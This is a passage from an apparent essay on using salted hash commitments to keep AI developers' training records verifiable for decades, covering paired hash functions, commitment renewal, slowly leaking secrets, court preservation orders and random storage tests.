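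The statement doesn't mention hash functions, but it gives two indirect reasons to think they are safe. First, it says that NIST's quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. One of these, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from SHA-2 or SHA-3 hash functions, so a serious break of those functions would have affected it. Second, the companies recommend moving to the new standards, which replace older encryption and signature methods but leave SHA-256 in place. Neither reason rules out some progress on collisions, since SLH-DSA mainly needs a hash function to resist second preimages.

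The statement is worrying for Pedersen commitments because they depend on the same discrete logarithm problem as elliptic-curve encryption, one of the older methods that the new standards replace. No outsider has confirmed that the discovery concerns this problem, but a developer with important Pedersen commitments has good reason to add hashes to them now. Aumasson's wider prediction, that language models won't break any established cryptographic scheme, also looks less likely to be right than it did in July.

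### Using two hash functions at once

A developer can hash every record with two functions and publish both results. To present a false record, it would need two files that collide under both functions, so the commitment stays binding as long as either function remains collision-resistant.

The warhead-tracking system that Perry and Zhukov built combines an American hash function from the SHA family with a Russian one from the GOST family, so each state can rely on the standard it trusts. The SHA function also compensates for a weakness in the 1994 Russian function in their code. Cryptographers showed in 2008 that finding a collision for the Russian function would take about 2^105 attempts instead of 2^128.

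A second 256-bit hash function protects against a flaw in the first, but the two together are not as strong as one 512-bit function. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that an attacker can build a very large set of files that all collide under the first function, then search that set for a pair that also collides under the second. For two functions of the usual design, this takes about 2^135 attempts, compared with 2^128 for a single 256-bit function.

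A developer who commits with two hash functions, in case one is later broken, should choose two that have little in common. SHA-512 would be a poor choice to pair with SHA-256, because the attack by Porechna and colleagues works on shortened versions of both. SHA-3 is a better choice because its internal design is different. Computing the second hash adds little time when the disk limits the speed of hashing, since the developer can feed both functions while reading the data once.

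Publishing two hashes of a record does not improve secrecy and may weaken it, because either hash function could turn out to reveal something about its input. Both hashes therefore need a long salt.

### Renewing a commitment

No choice made in 2026 is certain to last until 2046. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes a similar lesson from the US National Security Agency's advice of December 2, which treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. For commitments, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta explained how to change in 1992, and an internet standard for long-term archives adopted the idea in 2007. Suppose a developer published a SHA-256 root, R1, in 2026 and wants to renew it in 2034:

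1. It reads the complete record with its salts and checks that they still produce R1.
2. It chooses a new hash function and new salts. It builds a second tree in which each leaf covers a new salt, the old salt and the piece of data.
3. It hashes the root of this tree together with R1 and the evidence of R1's date. The result is R2.
4. It publishes R2 and obtains independent evidence of the new date.
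5. The inspector picks random positions, and the developer opens them under both roots. This shows early on whether the two trees contain the same data.
6. The developer keeps the record, both sets of salts, both roots and the evidence for both dates.

In 2046 an inspector checks a piece against R2 and then against R1. The match with R2 shows that the developer had the piece in 2034. Nobody could have forged a piece to fit R1 by then, so the match with R1 shows that the developer had it in 2026.

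Hashing only R1 with the new function would be much quicker, but it would fix only a 32-byte value that was already known to everyone. If somebody later learned to find second preimages for SHA-256, the developer could make a false record that also produces R1, and the new hash would still match.

Renewing a commitment takes little computation when the record is small. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, one machine would take about 14 hours to hash the minimum record for a run the size of Llama's, which is 65 terabytes. Hashing the middle record of 11 petabytes would take a hundred machines a day.

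The deadline for renewing a commitment depends on its type. A finished record with a secure date need not be rehashed until second-preimage attacks become feasible, which has never happened to a widely used cryptographic hash function. A growing log must change its hash function before collisions become feasible, because every new entry is a new commitment. Pedersen commitments must be supplemented with hashes before anyone can compute discrete logarithms. Renewing on a fixed schedule, such as every five years, would avoid arguments about when the danger begins and would have been frequent enough for SHA-1.

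### Secrets that leak slowly

Renewing a commitment can repair its binding, but nothing can restore its secrecy. If a developer publishes a hash without a salt, adding one later won't restore it, because anyone may already have copied the unsalted hash.

Several things make a committed record easier to guess over time, including faster chips and the disclosure of related records. An unsalted line in a compute log might have 2^60 plausible versions, given the possible project names, times, buildings and numbers of chips. A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second would need more than three years to try them all. If the developer then opens a neighbouring line for an inspector, revealing the format, the building and the project's name, only 2^40 versions of the first line might remain, and the same card could try them all in under two minutes.

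In 2014, New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips with the cab and licence numbers replaced by unsalted MD5 hashes. The numbers followed a few simple patterns, so there were only some tens of millions of possibilities. A software developer hashed them all and recovered the originals. The same attack would have worked on SHA-256, because it did not rely on MD5's weakness to collisions.

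Training data becomes easier to guess as more of it becomes available elsewhere. A hash of an unpublished manuscript reveals nothing useful in 2026, but if the manuscript appears in 2030, anyone can check whether a developer trained on it four years earlier. Outsiders can test the searchable hashes in Liu and Sharma's training records in the same way, and each newly released text collection gives them more passages to try.

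Every inclusion proof gives the inspector hashes of neighbouring pieces, so an inspector who keeps them can test guesses about the contents of those pieces for decades, even if the developer never publishes the hashes. Salts prevent this only while they stay secret. If the developer derives all the salts from one key to save space, a thief who steals the key in 2040 can test guesses against every hash an inspector has ever received.

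Most commercial secrets will probably matter little by 2046, when the settings of a 2026 model will be mainly of historical interest. But medical records in the training data may still concern living people, and states keep some secrets for longer. Those cases justify a salt much longer than the hash, like the 1,024 bits in the National Academies' example.

### Lost, deleted or withheld

When an inspector asks for the piece at a certain position, the developer can't hand over a substitute or deny that it committed to something there. If it produces nothing, everyone can see that something is missing. This is an improvement on an ordinary request for documents, but the developer can still refuse to open its archive.

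Courts can compel companies to preserve records. In May 2025, in the copyright suits against OpenAI, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The *New York Times* and other publishers had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of users obtaining their articles. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep conversations that users had asked it to erase, which it normally did within 30 days. The general duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the company still had to keep those it had already saved.

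A court that wants reliable evidence needs both a commitment and an order to preserve the data. The judge's order made OpenAI keep its logs but gave the publishers no independent way to check that the logs were unaltered. If OpenAI had instead published a root of its logs every day, it could still have deleted them, and the publishers would have learned only that something was gone.

OpenAI deleted two collections of books from its training data in 2022, before authors sued it in the same court, and the two sides fought over internal messages that might explain why. A commitment to the data might still have helped the authors, because they already have the text of their books. To prove whether that exact text was included, the developer only needs to have kept the salts and the tree, which take up a small fraction of the space the data does. But the author's copy would have to match the committed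 one byte for byte, which is unlikely for a scanned or converted book.

Developers sometimes have to delete data, for instance when someone exercises a right to erasure. They can delete the data and its salt but keep the leaf's hash, so that inclusion proofs for the remaining data still work. Without the salt, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the deleted data. The developer should also record each deletion, with its date and legal reason, in an append-only log. Otherwise an inspector years later couldn't distinguish a lawful erasure from a recent attempt to hide evidence.

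If part of the committed data is missing, rules outside the commitment have to set the consequences. US federal courts may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if they find that the party meant to keep it from the other side, and a root contains no evidence of intent. A treaty or licence could instead count every failed opening as a violation, whatever the cause, but that would punish honest developers whose disks failed. The plaintext needs a custodian besides the developer, such as a court-appointed archive that stores an encrypted copy while several institutions each hold part of the key.

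### Testing that the data still exists

An inspector can check before 2036 whether the developer still has the archived data. In Perry and Zhukov's system, states regularly challenge each other to open parts of old commitments, mainly to build trust in the declarations. The same routine could test storage. Once a year, a public random number would select 300 pieces of the archive, and the developer would have to open them within a few days. If necessary, this could happen in a sealed room, so that the inspector sees only whether the pieces match the commitment. By the usual sampling rule, one test would probably reveal the problem if 1% of the pieces were missing. Ten yearly tests, each with a new random number, would be as likely to reveal it if 0.1% had been missing from the start.

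Random sampling is very unlikely to find one missing document among billions. An erasure code addresses this by adding extra pieces computed from the original ones. Suppose the developer adds 25% more pieces, so that any 80% of the total are enough to rebuild everything, even if a few disks break. To make even one document unrecoverable, the developer would have to delete more than a fifth of all the pieces, and opening 30 pieces at random would expose that with a probability of about 99.9%. The code has to span the whole record. If it covered small groups of pieces separately, the developer could delete one entire group with little risk of detection.

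In 2007, Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski combined error-correcting codes with random challenges so that customers could check that a storage company still had their files. Those customers wanted their data back, but a developer may prefer that some of its data disappear. The inspector should therefore also check that the extra pieces added by the code are correct, by recomputing a random sample of them soon after the commitment.

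Passing the test proves that the developer can produce a piece, but not that the developer stored it. A developer that has deleted a checkpoint may be able to recompute it from the previous one before the deadline. This does no harm while the original chips still work, but once they are gone, the developer can no longer recompute the checkpoint exactly. The tests should therefore continue after the hardware is retired, and they should include checkpoints.

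Regular tests also help an inspector judge whether a developer lost its data or is hiding it, which the root alone cannot show. If the developer passed in January 2031 and failed in January 2032, the inspector knows roughly when the data disappeared and can question the staff who ran the archive that year. If the developer passed every test until 2035, but is asked about one awkward dataset in 2036 and says that only this part is unreadable, the erasure code makes the excuse very hard to believe.
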